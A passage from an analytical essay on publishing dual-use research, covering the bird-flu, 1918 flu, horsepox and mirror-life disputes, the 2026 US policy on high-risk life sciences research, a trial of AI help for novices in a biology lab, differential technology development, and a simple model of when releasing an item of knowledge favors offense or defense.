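The available options had changed too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the expected harm is 10 if officials publish a summary and send the details to trusted laboratories, 12 if they publish everything, and 14 if they publish the summary and share the details with nobody. With the same three estimates, full publication is a mistake in December, when sharing the details securely looks possible, and the best choice in March, when it doesn't. The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information they needed, and would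 cooperate less against a future pandemic.

Finally, the board described its test differently. In January, members said they had weighed the harm of publication against the benefits. The March report strongly supports unrestricted publication by default. It allows exceptions only if someone could directly misuse the information to pose a significant and near-term risk, or if the risk is too great for any benefit to justify. A paper that slightly raises the expected harm over twenty years could fail the January test and pass the March one.

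Collins accepted the new advice in April (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, 2012). Both journals published the papers within a few months.

Most of the benefit the majority expected was protection against a natural pandemic. Even if the papers favored offense when only deliberate misuse is counted, they could still have been worth publishing. The board judged the overall value of publication, so its vote doesn't show whether members thought the papers favored offense in that narrower sense.

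It's hard to say which of the board's judgments was better. Nobody is known to have used the papers for an attack, but very few people would try, so the lack of an attack is weak evidence about the risk in 2012. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Lewis, Millett and colleagues considered the arguments over publication largely unresolved. They also warned that suppressing information at a late stage can backfire, because a public argument about whether a paper is too dangerous to print alerts bad actors to it. Fouchier had presented his work at a conference in Malta before the board saw the manuscript.

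### The 1918 flu and horsepox

The same board had approved an apparently more alarming publication in 2005. That October, American scientists published the last part of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed at least 50 million people, and described a reconstructed live version. The board reviewed the reconstruction paper at short notice and voted unanimously for publication, asking the authors to explain the public health benefits and the safety precautions.

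Supporters of publication included Anthony Fauci, who directed the NIH institute for infectious diseases, and Julie Gerberding, who directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They argued that more scientists would work on preventing a pandemic if the results were widely available. Other supporters hoped that learning why the virus had been so deadly would help people recognize the next dangerous strain. They also pointed out that many people had some immunity because descendants of the virus had continued to circulate. The technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy wrote in the *New York Times* that publishing the genome was extremely foolish and compared it to publishing the design of a weapon of mass destruction. They wanted a huge program to develop defenses against viruses, and tight limits on genomes like this one.

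In January 2018, *PLOS ONE* published a paper by the Canadian virologist David Evans and colleagues, who had made horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox isn't considered a danger to people, but it is related to smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated. A company hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine had paid for the work. Evans also thought governments had to accept that someone could bring smallpox back and should plan for it. The journal's review committee decided the benefits outweighed the risks.

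Critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz replied that the medical benefit was small because safer vaccines were already available. They also thought the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox. The warning was hardly new either, since other scientists had made poliovirus from scratch in 2002.

In both disputes, supporters said publication would alert officials and lead to better treatments or vaccines. The case for an alert was stronger when few people knew about the danger, but so was the critics' case about attackers, who were then less likely to know how to exploit it. The 1918 genome was new to everyone, so defenders and attackers both had a lot to gain from it. In the horsepox dispute, Evans thought officials knew in principle that smallpox could return but were doing too little about it. His critics thought most would-be attackers also knew this in principle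 but lacked the skill to act on it. Neither view can be checked by reading the paper more carefully, because both depend on what other people know and how they will respond.

The promised benefits of research that makes viruses more dangerous are still in dispute. Wain-Hobson (2026), a critic of this research, asks in *Headwinds and harm* for one example where it has helped develop diagnostics, drugs or vaccines. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff had argued in the *Baltimore Sun* that the United States needs gain-of-function research, which changes what an organism can do, to fight future pandemics. Wain-Hobson accuses them of merging this broad category with the much smaller set of experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous. If he is right, successes from ordinary gain-of-function work are not evidence that the more dangerous experiments are useful.

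### Why software's rules transfer badly

Lewis and colleagues mention computing only briefly, but their analysis helps explain why lessons from software disclosure can mislead in biology. A single person can exploit a flaw in a banking program, but only a large state could build a nuclear weapon, even with perfect instructions. Biological knowledge can fall anywhere between these cases. People who want to misuse it may lack money, time, equipment or the practical skills that scientists rarely write down, so a finding that would be dangerous in the hands of a government could be useless to a lone terrorist.

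These limits can weaken over time. Published biological information can become more dangerous as the techniques for using it get cheaper, whereas a software flaw usually becomes less dangerous after disclosure because people install the patch. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend judging a finding by expected future technology as well as by what exists now.

Security experts often say that attackers will rediscover a flaw anyway. Lewis and colleagues think this is a good reason to publish when the likely attackers are few and highly skilled. If there are many unskilled attackers, publishing even an easy discovery can be risky, because many of them would never have made it on their own. They also see some value in obscurity. For example, scientists can avoid pointing out how somebody might misuse a result, or describe it in language that only specialists easily follow. They admit this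 may not work for long as more people gain access to scientific knowledge.

They note another difficulty in the bird-flu case, where the natural virus could also be counted as a threat. Publishing the details helps people who would misuse them, but withholding them makes it harder to monitor and control the natural virus. Software maintainers don't face this dilemma, because a flaw does nothing until somebody exploits it.

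Lewis and colleagues use two other cases to argue that the worst possible outcome should affect how strong the reasons for publishing need to be. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice reported that a modified mousepox virus had killed vaccinated mice. Some people feared that somebody could do the same with smallpox. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, partly because another team might otherwise make a dangerous virus without realizing it. Lewis and colleagues thought the reasons for publishing might need to be stronger because the worst case would threaten civilization.

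In the other case, from 2013, researchers withheld the genetic sequence of what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin because they thought no antitoxin worked against it. This prevented most other laboratories from working on a treatment and made it harder to discover that the researchers were wrong about the antitoxin. When other scientists eventually obtained samples, they found that an existing antitoxin worked.

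Lewis and colleagues recommend caution when the degree of hazard is uncertain, since underestimating a danger is usually worse than overestimating it. They also consider information that clarifies the hazard very valuable. Being cautious can conflict with getting that information. With the toxin, withholding the sequence was the cautious choice, but other laboratories needed access to establish that the danger was smaller than it seemed.

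### When the warning is the release

Lewis and colleagues give two examples of warnings that encouraged biological weapons programs instead of deterring them. Japan inferred from the international ban on biological weapons in the 1920s that the Western powers thought such weapons were useful, and developed them. American worries about bioterrorism later prompted al-Qaeda to begin a program. In Bostrom's terms, these were attention hazards, because they drew attackers' attention to an option they might otherwise have neglected.

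In December 2024, 38 scientists accepted a similar risk when they published "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" in *Science*, alongside a technical report of about 300 pages. Mirror bacteria, which nobody has made, would be built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Some of the scientists had once hoped to build such cells. The group warned that mirror bacteria might escape many of the natural defenses that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and could cause a catastrophe if they spread. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts, unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe.

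The group had no vaccine or other fix to offer. Its warning could protect people only by persuading scientists not to build the bacteria, so the group had to publish enough of its reasons for fearing them to convince scientists and funders. But anyone who wants to cause a catastrophe can read those reasons too.

Several facts suggest that the release favored defense. The group estimated that making mirror bacteria was at least a decade away and would take a large investment, so an attacker who read the report could do little with it soon. The people closest to making them were well-intentioned scientists, who could stop. Without a warning, they might have continued until the method was almost ready and much harder to contain. A private warning might have reached the laboratories already working on the problem, but not those that would have started later.

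The case against publishing the warning depends mostly on what happens later. The technical barriers may fall, and a government looking for weapons in twenty years will still be able to read a careful explanation of why this one would be terrible. Restraint also fails if even one capable laboratory takes part in a weapons program.

The warning seems to have influenced policy. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) forbids federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Wain-Hobson welcomed this, saying it matched the thinking of many who signed the article. The policy covers only federally funded work, however. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article about the new policy, no government had banned the research by law, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

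### What a trial with novices showed

With AI systems, researchers can test who gains from biological knowledge. One researcher described such a test in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He recalled that OpenAI's model o3 had beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). That result didn't show whether a beginner with the model's help could do laboratory work.

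*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters turned off. Participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 for a series of laboratory tasks. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks, which was 5.2% in the AI group and 6.6% in the internet-only group.

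This difference is 4 people out of 77 against 5 out of 76. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, which ran the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could have swung the result. A rough calculation gives a 95% range for the effect of AI from about 9 percentage points worse to 6 points better, and the upper end would mean AI nearly doubled the success rate. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit that would matter if thousands of people tried.

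The individual tasks give more precise estimates because about half of the participants succeeded at each one. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks measured. By combining the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the range includes no benefit.

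Beginners' lack of practical skill, which no text could give them, may explain only part of the weak result. SecureBio and RAND analyzed the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Better models might remove this obstacle without any change in the users, so a reassuring result from mid-2025 is a poor guide to later models.

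The trial also tested only people without laboratory experience, whereas Shevlane and Dafoe expect the biggest gains among people with enough skill to apply an answer but not enough to find it alone. It didn't compare attackers with defenders either. A beginner who learns laboratory work faster could be a would-be terrorist or a new technician at a public health agency, so even a large benefit from AI in such a trial wouldn't show which side benefits more.

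### The American rules in late 2026

US oversight has grown stricter since the bird-flu dispute. On March 29, 2012, the day the board began reconsidering the papers, the government released a policy for reviewing risky research as early as possible, not just before publication. The current policy, dated July 20, 2026, replaces that one and its successors from 2014, 2017 and 2024. It implements Executive Order 14292, which President Trump signed in May 2025.

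The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible or reviving an extinct one, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, says this includes both the kind of experiments that Fouchier and Kawaoka did and the revival of the 1918 virus. The government has therefore stopped funding two lines of research that its advisers had approved for publication.

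The advisers may still have been right about publication. The new policy concerns whether anyone should do the experiments, and a laboratory accident can kill people even if the results are never published. By 2012, researchers had already done the experiments, so refusing to publish could not have reduced the risk of an accident during them.

If a project merely could lead to one of the seven outcomes, a new independent board must review it and confirm that it falls outside the ban. The researcher and a committee at their institution must first assess its risks and benefits. The harms the policy tells them to consider can include an information hazard, so what readers might learn from an experiment can count against funding it.

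The older rules relied more on lists of agents and experiments, while under the new policy reviewers judge risks directly. The policy can therefore cover a danger that nobody has listed, but reviewers may disagree. The article on 虎嗅网 quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a coauthor of *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, thought the policy would discourage all research on infectious disease. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) urged agencies to adopt explicit criteria.

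Much of the system was still being set up in late 2026. The policy gave agencies until November 17 to issue guidance, and institutions have until January 16, 2027, to form review committees. Projects that agencies suspended in 2025 stay suspended until the guidance and the new review process are in place. There are about 40 of them, according to 虎嗅网, and roughly half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

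The government enforces the ban mainly through its funding. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy only encourages companies that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, though failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracts. Jones Day (2026) noted in November that, according to the policy itself, stopping all such research would require new legislation.

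Rules for buying synthetic DNA have a similar gap. According to Harvard Medical School, NIH guidance from November 13 will require federally funded researchers, starting on July 13, 2027, to buy from suppliers that follow the government's screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to extend the requirement to all buyers.

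The ban also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a researcher asks for funding to make something designed on a computer. The White House plans to convene a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology. Until the rules change, an AI system could design a dangerous agent and explain the design to a user without anyone violating the ban.

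## Differential technology development: judging by order of arrival

Differential technology development is a strategy of influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that protection against a danger comes before the danger. The committees that argued over bird flu mostly asked whether publishing one paper would do more harm than good. People using this strategy compare several pieces of research and ask which should come first.

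Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing a way to make a virus more contagious would cause 50 units of expected harm today, but only 5 once most people had a vaccine against that family of viruses. The method favors offense in both cases, because withholding it would cause no harm. A reviewer who considers only the method would reject it, but a funder who also considers the order of arrival would pay for the vaccine now and reconsider the method once most people are vaccinated, when its medical benefits may outweigh the 5 units of harm.

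### From Bostrom to Sandbrink and colleagues

The idea of differential technology development is much older than the term. During China's Warring States period, the followers of Mo Zi tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states and taught cities how to withstand a siege. Sandberg suggests in *Differential Technology Development* that this may be the earliest attempt to speed up some technologies to limit the harm from others.

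*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) introduced the modern term while discussing why bans fail. Bostrom thought nobody could reliably prevent a technology with large commercial potential if it needs no rare materials or big factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal with tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order, so he proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biology, that means promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

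Bostrom called a development neutral for security if it advances offense and defense equally, unless a country that "we identify as responsible" makes it first. Under that exception, the same discovery can be good or bad depending on who has it and who is judging.

His 2014 book *Superintelligence* made timing more prominent. The online guide *Differential technology development* quotes a passage in which he says that it matters who develops a technology, when and in what context, and that funders can change all three.

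Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs, Jacob Swett, Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg then wrote *Differential technology development* (2022), a working paper for people who set research policy. Their principle is to change when technologies arrive so that one can reduce the risks of another. They pointed out that governments already do this when they favor low-emission energy. They concluded that it is sometimes possible to foresee a technology's effects and to change its timing, and that the strategy can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), renamed the principle and mentioned halting a technology as well as delaying it.

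Knowledge can also arrive in a better or worse order. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* quotes Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who wanted to prioritize risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress. Their focus on intellectual progress fits an answerer better than a focus on technology does, because an answerer provides explanations and designs that other people use to build machines.

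### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

Sandbrink and his coauthors distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk. The definitions and examples below come from Sandberg, but he doesn't classify the weak points in pathogens or the broad vaccine.

| Kind | How it reduces the risk | General example | Example from biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Equipment that captures a power plant's carbon emissions | Weak points that scientists deliberately build into a modified pathogen |
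| Defensive | Leaves the technology as it is and limits the damage | Seat belts and airbags | A vaccine against a whole class of pathogens |
| Substitute | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels | Animal vaccines that don't rely on a virus spreading by itself |

A safety technology depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the risky one. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks meant to prevent unauthorized use. Many officers resented them, installation lagged for years, and the codes may have been all zeros. Sandberg concludes that safety features added late often do little, so order matters within a single project as well as between technologies.

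Safer substitutes work only on people who want a technology's benefits and would happily do without its dangers. Cheap solar power gives a utility a good reason to close a coal plant, but it does not dissuade a government that wants enriched uranium for a bomb.

### Will every important technology arrive anyway?

Much of the interest in ordering comes from Bostrom's technology completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991.

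If the conjecture is true, withholding a dangerous finding only delays the technology, and what matters is how people use the delay. Steering technology can still reduce harm, because a weapon that arrives ten years after its remedy does much less harm than one that arrives ten years before it. The article *Differential technological development* notes that Bostrom considered and rejected the common argument that steering is futile because anything feasible will come eventually.

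Taken literally, the conjecture is false, since there are far more possible machines than anyone has the resources to build. Sandberg finds this objection uninteresting because the conjecture is about important capabilities. A better objection is that people have sometimes held back important capabilities. A United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them has stayed low. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and those bans seem to have held.

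Sandberg finds that bans tend to work if the technology needs large, visible facilities, if few people want it, or if one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail for things that people badly want and can make cheaply in small, hidden places, such as recreational drugs. By these criteria, a dangerous idea short enough to fit in a text message is among the hardest things to ban. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the spread of strong encryption and largely failed, because code is easy to copy.

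Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. Most people are better off with locks on their houses, even though a determined burglar can get past them. He also suggests that public opposition has stopped or greatly delayed some nuclear technologies by making them too expensive to develop, even though they once had large commercial potential.

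The conjecture is about the whole future, while a decision about releasing something usually concerns the next few decades. For that decision, it is reasonable to treat a capability's arrival as given if somebody will probably get it soon. That is plausible for many software attacks and much less so for mirror bacteria. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked everyone never to build them, rather than to wait until a defense existed. Anyone who treated their arrival as certain would give up a chance of preventing them altogether.

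### Can anyone change the order?

Sandberg argues that the order in which technologies arrive is often an accident. Many develop slowly and independently, and some exist for a long time before anyone invests in them. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas.

Sandberg's main example of deliberate acceleration is solar power. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of its starting level. Buyers and governments who paid for panels when they were uncompetitive helped make them cheap. The Manhattan Project and the Moon landings probably came a decade or more sooner than they otherwise would have, but Sandberg considers them poor models because each took a noticeable share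 of a superpower's budget during an arms race. He expects money to achieve the most in neglected or unglamorous fields, where people learn a lot from early work.

Some technologies can only arrive in one order. For example, nobody could build a telescope before making clear glass. Slowing a technology is harder than speeding one up, because one willing funder is enough to accelerate a protective technology, while a delay fails if a single capable group ignores it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) doubts that countries could easily coordinate enough to slow a technology. In practice, the strategy is therefore mostly to speed up protective technologies.

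*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) offers a reason to think that nobody needs to choose between technologies at all. In its model, large organizations use the newest science to protect people, and small groups that might attack them get the same science T years later. If science grows at a rate g, the small groups are behind by a factor of (1 + g)^T. Let s and o stand for how much protective and offensive capability each unit of science yields. The ratio of protective to offensive capability is then

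$$R = \frac{s}{o}(1+g)^T$$

R rises with g even if science produces far more offense than defense. With s = o and a lag of 20 years, R is about 1.5 when science grows by 2% a year and 2.2 when it grows by 4%. Faster science helps because it widens the gap between the large organizations and everyone behind them.

The model also allows for AI that gives small groups a fraction x of what they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes

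$$R = \frac{s}{o}\cdot\frac{1}{x + (1-x)/(1+g)^T}$$

If x is one half, the two values of R fall to about 1.2 and 1.4. If x is 1, R equals s/o however fast science grows, so speed no longer helps. A question-answering system that explains the newest science equally well to everybody pushes x toward 1. The case for speeding up all science therefore weakens as such systems improve, and the choice of what to accelerate matters more.

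The model also assumes that attackers are small and poorly equipped. A government with its own weapons laboratories isn't T years behind anyone.

### Can anyone foresee the effects?

Changing the order in which technologies arrive is worthwhile only if someone can tell which technology is dangerous and which protects against it. Sandberg gives two examples of people who got this badly wrong.

When Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether it would make war more terrible, Maxim said it would make war impossible. By 1914 machine guns did help armies hold their ground, so Maxim might have been right if the question had been whether the gun favored offense or defense. But he wrongly assumed that generals would notice this advantage and stop attacking. He also had guns to sell, so he was unlikely to conclude that they would make war more terrible.

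In the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. He was told that the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to block its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in the stealth bomber project. The censors, whose job was to catch results like this one, may have considered only whether their own armed forces wanted it, not what an enemy could do with it.

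Sandberg thinks people can still foresee a technology's effects in some circumstances:

- **The risk comes from a defining feature.** Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so scientists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive long before anyone built them. Experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible are risky for a similarly obvious reason.
- **The technology improves in small steps.** People have experience with earlier versions and can extrapolate. Sandberg uses language models as an example, since better ones would foreseeably produce better scams.
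- **The technology spreads slowly or under control.** Engineers had decades to study car crashes and invent remedies while cars became common.

Ufimtsev's work was a fairly easy case by the first of these, since an aircraft that reflects no radar is obviously hard to shoot down, but the censors still missed it. Sandberg's conditions describe when an alert person could make the right forecast. They don't guarantee that an official will.

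Nielsen doubts that even well-informed people can reliably tell defensive technologies from offensive ones. In his experience, they often say a technology is obviously one or the other, but disagree about which. A device that links a brain to a computer might help people keep up with advanced AI, or might let a company or government control them. Vaccines seem more clearly defensive, but an army could vaccinate its own soldiers and then spread the disease. He still counts vaccines as defensive overall, and has no such doubts about fire-resistant building materials or safer aircraft.

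Bostrom's 2002 list is a good test because it is old enough to judge in hindsight. It includes surveillance among the technologies that reduce many risks, while Nielsen expects surveillance to increase risk by default. Bostrom also wanted superintelligence early, partly because it could speed up defenses against self-replicating machines. Nielsen objects that it might help attackers more. He thinks few people today would count work on superintelligence as protective, and suggests the answer has changed because more people were publicly worried about nanotechnology in 2002. If so, a ranking of technologies depends partly on which disaster people worry about at the time, so Nielsen recommends repeating the assessments regularly and getting them from independent people with different backgrounds.

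### When the defense needs the dangerous finding

The advice to develop defenses first fails when defenders need the dangerous finding to build them. The withheld botulinum toxin sequence was one such case, because other laboratories needed it to work on a treatment.

Suppose attackers need two years to turn a published finding into a weapon, and defenders need five years to turn it into a remedy. If scientists publish it now, people are exposed from year 2 to year 5. If they publish it four years from now, people are exposed from year 6 to year 9. The delay postpones the three-year exposure without shortening it, and also postpones any other benefits of the finding.

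Delay helps if defenders can use the time for work that doesn't depend on the finding, such as building vaccine factories, improving hospital ventilation or setting up a system for detecting outbreaks. If these preparations cut the five years to three, the exposure falls to one year. If nobody has a plan or a budget for those four years, the delay does little more than postpone the exposure.

Delaying publication can also make things worse. For example, attackers might discover the finding themselves in year 3, tell nobody, and have a weapon in year 5. If defenders learn of the finding only when scientists publish it in year 4, and have no remedy until year 9, they are exposed for four years.

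Giving the finding to defenders first does better than either choice, if it works. In this example, a three-year head start over attackers would close the gap. But perhaps hundreds of people would have to keep the secret for those three years, and the bird-flu episode showed how hard it is to set up such an arrangement after the research is finished.

Bostrom's argument for early superintelligence has the same structure, because he hoped that superintelligence, though dangerous, would help build defenses against other dangers. But safety research also needs time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that delaying advanced AI is worthwhile for as long as each extra year of safety research removes more risk than the year adds from other dangerous technologies. Since safety research presumably has diminishing returns, a hundred-year delay could be unwise even if a one-year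 delay is wise.

### Defensive acceleration

The best-known version of the strategy today came from outside academic research. In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, published an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for technology but wanted people to favor technologies that protect over those that harm. He called this d/acc, with the "d" standing for several words, including defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

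Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, contrasts his view with three others that each drop one part of it. Decentralizing technology without regard for defense would leave the world in constant danger of catastrophe, or of rule by whoever offers protection. Putting defense under central control would require trusting the center, which may itself be the source of the risk. Slowing technology down would mean losing its benefits while the least scrupulous country pulled ahead.

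He imagines a pandemic in 2042. Filtered air already slows the spread of disease, cheap sensors detect the new virus after a software update, and any modern medical facility can make a vaccine from open instructions. About 60% of people follow basic advice, and the outbreak dies out within two months. Nobody has to identify the attacker or forbid any research. Most of these tools would also help against natural diseases, so they would be worth having even if the forecasts of attacks were wrong.

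The objection Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligence might be six years away, which may not leave time to build all these defenses, so people also have to slow down the dangerous work. He accepted much of this. He suggested making AI users, developers and deployers legally liable for damage, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks, which would give them a reason to secure it. If that proved too weak, he would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One design would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that stops the hardware from running without weekly approval from three international bodies. Buterin had begun with acceleration but now proposed delay as well, much as Bostrom had recommended in 2002.

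The idea has since spread. The Course Correct notes that OpenAI describes its Rosalind Biodefense program as a way to advance defensive acceleration in biology. The essay criticizes what it calls naive defensive acceleration, the belief that safety is mainly a matter of building defensive technology faster. It accepts the strongest argument for the approach, that society can't learn by trial and error from a technology whose first failure might be a catastrophe. But there is no single balance between offense and defense to improve, so a defense against one enemy can invite attack from another. The author also doubts that better defenses will deter many attackers, especially great powers, and worries that they distract people from alliances, threat investigation, and the political institutions responsible for both.

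This criticism is strongest for rival states, since either side might strike first and a shield can look like preparation for an attack. It applies much less to defense against a lone terrorist with a virus, as the essay acknowledges, because clean indoor air threatens nobody. Buterin and his critic disagree more deeply about whom to rely on. Buterin wants tools that protect people even if nobody trustworthy is in charge, while his critic thinks only competent governments can steer those tools well.

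*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives a different reason for doubt. If everyone has access to advanced AI, defenses have to be good enough against every weapon of mass destruction, because one gap could be fatal. Suppose there are five such weapons and an 80% chance of an adequate defense against each. If the chances are independent, the probability of adequate defenses against all five is about 33%. The paper grants that defensive acceleration could prevent some disasters, and going from no adequate defenses to four out of five would be a great improvement.

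### Encryption that quantum computers can't break

Post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, is the clearest case in the strategy's favor. Much of today's encryption relies on problems that ordinary computers can't solve in any reasonable time, such as finding the factors of a very large number. A powerful enough quantum computer could use quantum physics to solve them quickly. Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to break nearly all current encryption, and says that the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to have replacements in place first.

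This case avoids almost every problem found in the other cases. The danger comes from a defining feature of quantum computers, so cryptographers could foresee it long before anyone had a machine that could do the damage. The remedy acts directly on the danger and improves something that already exists, which Sandberg considers a good sign for any technical fix. Defenders don't need the dangerous technology first, because the new methods run on ordinary computers. Publishing those methods gives attackers almost no help. Nobody has to delay quantum computers, so their scientific uses don't suffer.

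Even here, the defense can arrive too late. An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages now and read them once a machine can break the encryption. Suppose replacing the old encryption takes 8 years, the machine arrives in 15, and some messages have to stay secret for 10. Messages sent with the old encryption after year 5 will still be sensitive in year 15, so three years of them are exposed even though the replacement was finished seven years before the machine arrived. The new methods might also have undiscovered weaknesses. They protect only the organizations that install them, and installing them could take some companies as long as any other update.

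## How easily a judgment reverses

Nearly everything about post-quantum encryption favors defenders, which makes it easy to judge. Most findings help both sides in some way, and a judgment about them can reverse when somebody corrects a single estimate. An answerer that chose what to release by judging which side each item favors would depend on an argument with four premises:

1. For any given recipients, defenses and levels of effort, an item of knowledge definitely favors offense or defense.
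2. The judge can find out who the recipients are, what defenses exist and how hard each side will work.
3. The item keeps favoring the same side for as long as it stays public.
4. Errors in separate judgments don't add up.

Anyone who accepts all four can release what favors defense, withhold what favors offense, and expect less misuse as a result.

### How one estimate can change the answer

The calculation below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. To show how good the defense has to be, it rearranges the threshold that Shapiro and Siegel derived for weaknesses a government already knows about.

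Consider one attack that depends on one item of knowledge, and one group that will attack as soon as it has the item. Let c be the chance that the group gets the item without a release. Let b be the chance that defenders stop the attack if nobody releases the item, and q the chance that they stop it after a release. Without a release, the attackers have to get the item and then get past the defenses, so the attack succeeds with probability c(1 − b). After a release they certainly have the item, and the attack succeeds with probability 1 − q. Release favors defense when 1 − q is less than c(1 − b), or equivalently when

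$$q > 1 - c(1-b)$$

Suppose defenders would stop the attack 10% of the time without a release and 60% of the time after one, so b = 0.1 and q = 0.6.

| Chance c that attackers get the item anyway | Attack succeeds without release | Attack succeeds after release | q must exceed | Release favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Defense |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.64 | Offense |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.91 | Offense |
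| 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.40 | 0.991 | Offense |

The answer changes when c, the chance that criminals will discover something on their own, is about 0.44. Hardly anybody could tell whether that chance is 40% or 50%. Even with records to count, the two 2017 studies of how often people rediscover software flaws differed by a factor of about three.

The judgment also depends on the period considered. If attackers have a 10% chance of finding the item each year, c is 0.41 over five years and 0.47 over six. If b and q stay the same, a judge will say that release favors offense over five years but defense over six.

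Getting the sign wrong near the threshold can be a minor or a serious mistake, depending on how much harm the attack would do. At c = 0.4, release raises the chance of a successful attack by only 4 percentage points. That is a small mistake if the attack would take down a shop's website, but if it would kill a million people, release adds 40,000 expected deaths.

In the last row of the table, almost nobody could make the discovery alone, so defenders would have to stop more than 99.1% of attacks for release to favor defense. An answerer far more capable than its users would often face this situation, at least until similar systems became common.

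### What "favors" leaves open

The premise that an item has a definite direction is almost true by definition, since b, c and q determine which probability is larger. But people have to make some choices that the facts don't settle before they can assign those numbers.

For example, suppose attackers have a 10% chance of discovering a method themselves, but a 50% chance of having it soon if we also count papers that rival laboratories are about to publish. With b = 0.1 and q = 0.6, release favors offense if we use the 10% figure and defense if we use the 50% figure. Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore rival papers, while a judge estimating the effect of this one release would include them. The two judges can therefore reach opposite verdicts even if they agree about what the laboratories and criminals will do.

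The judgment also depends on how much research is being assessed. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss whether to assess a single paper or the more general method it contributes to. They consider AI as a whole too broad a category, because knowledge of how to build a lie detector may have a different offense-defense balance from knowledge of how to build a robotic soldier. A paper that improves one detector can favor defense even if the research it belongs to mostly helps people evade detectors.

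The calculation's most important omission is that an answer can also block attacks other than the one it makes possible. In the case where c is 0.01, release raises the expected number of successful attacks by 0.391. But the answer might also explain a general mistake that programmers make, giving defenders a 1 in 100 chance of stopping each of fifty other attacks of the same size. That would prevent 0.5 successful attacks on average, so release would favor defense. Basic discoveries in biology and computing often have this wider value, which is hard to estimate because the benefit goes to many people who may never trace it to the discovery. Sandberg similarly expects judgments to be much less reliable for general-purpose technologies than for those with mainly direct effects.

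The calculation also treats attackers as one group, although they differ in skill and in what they would have learned anyway.

### Do judges agree about the risks?

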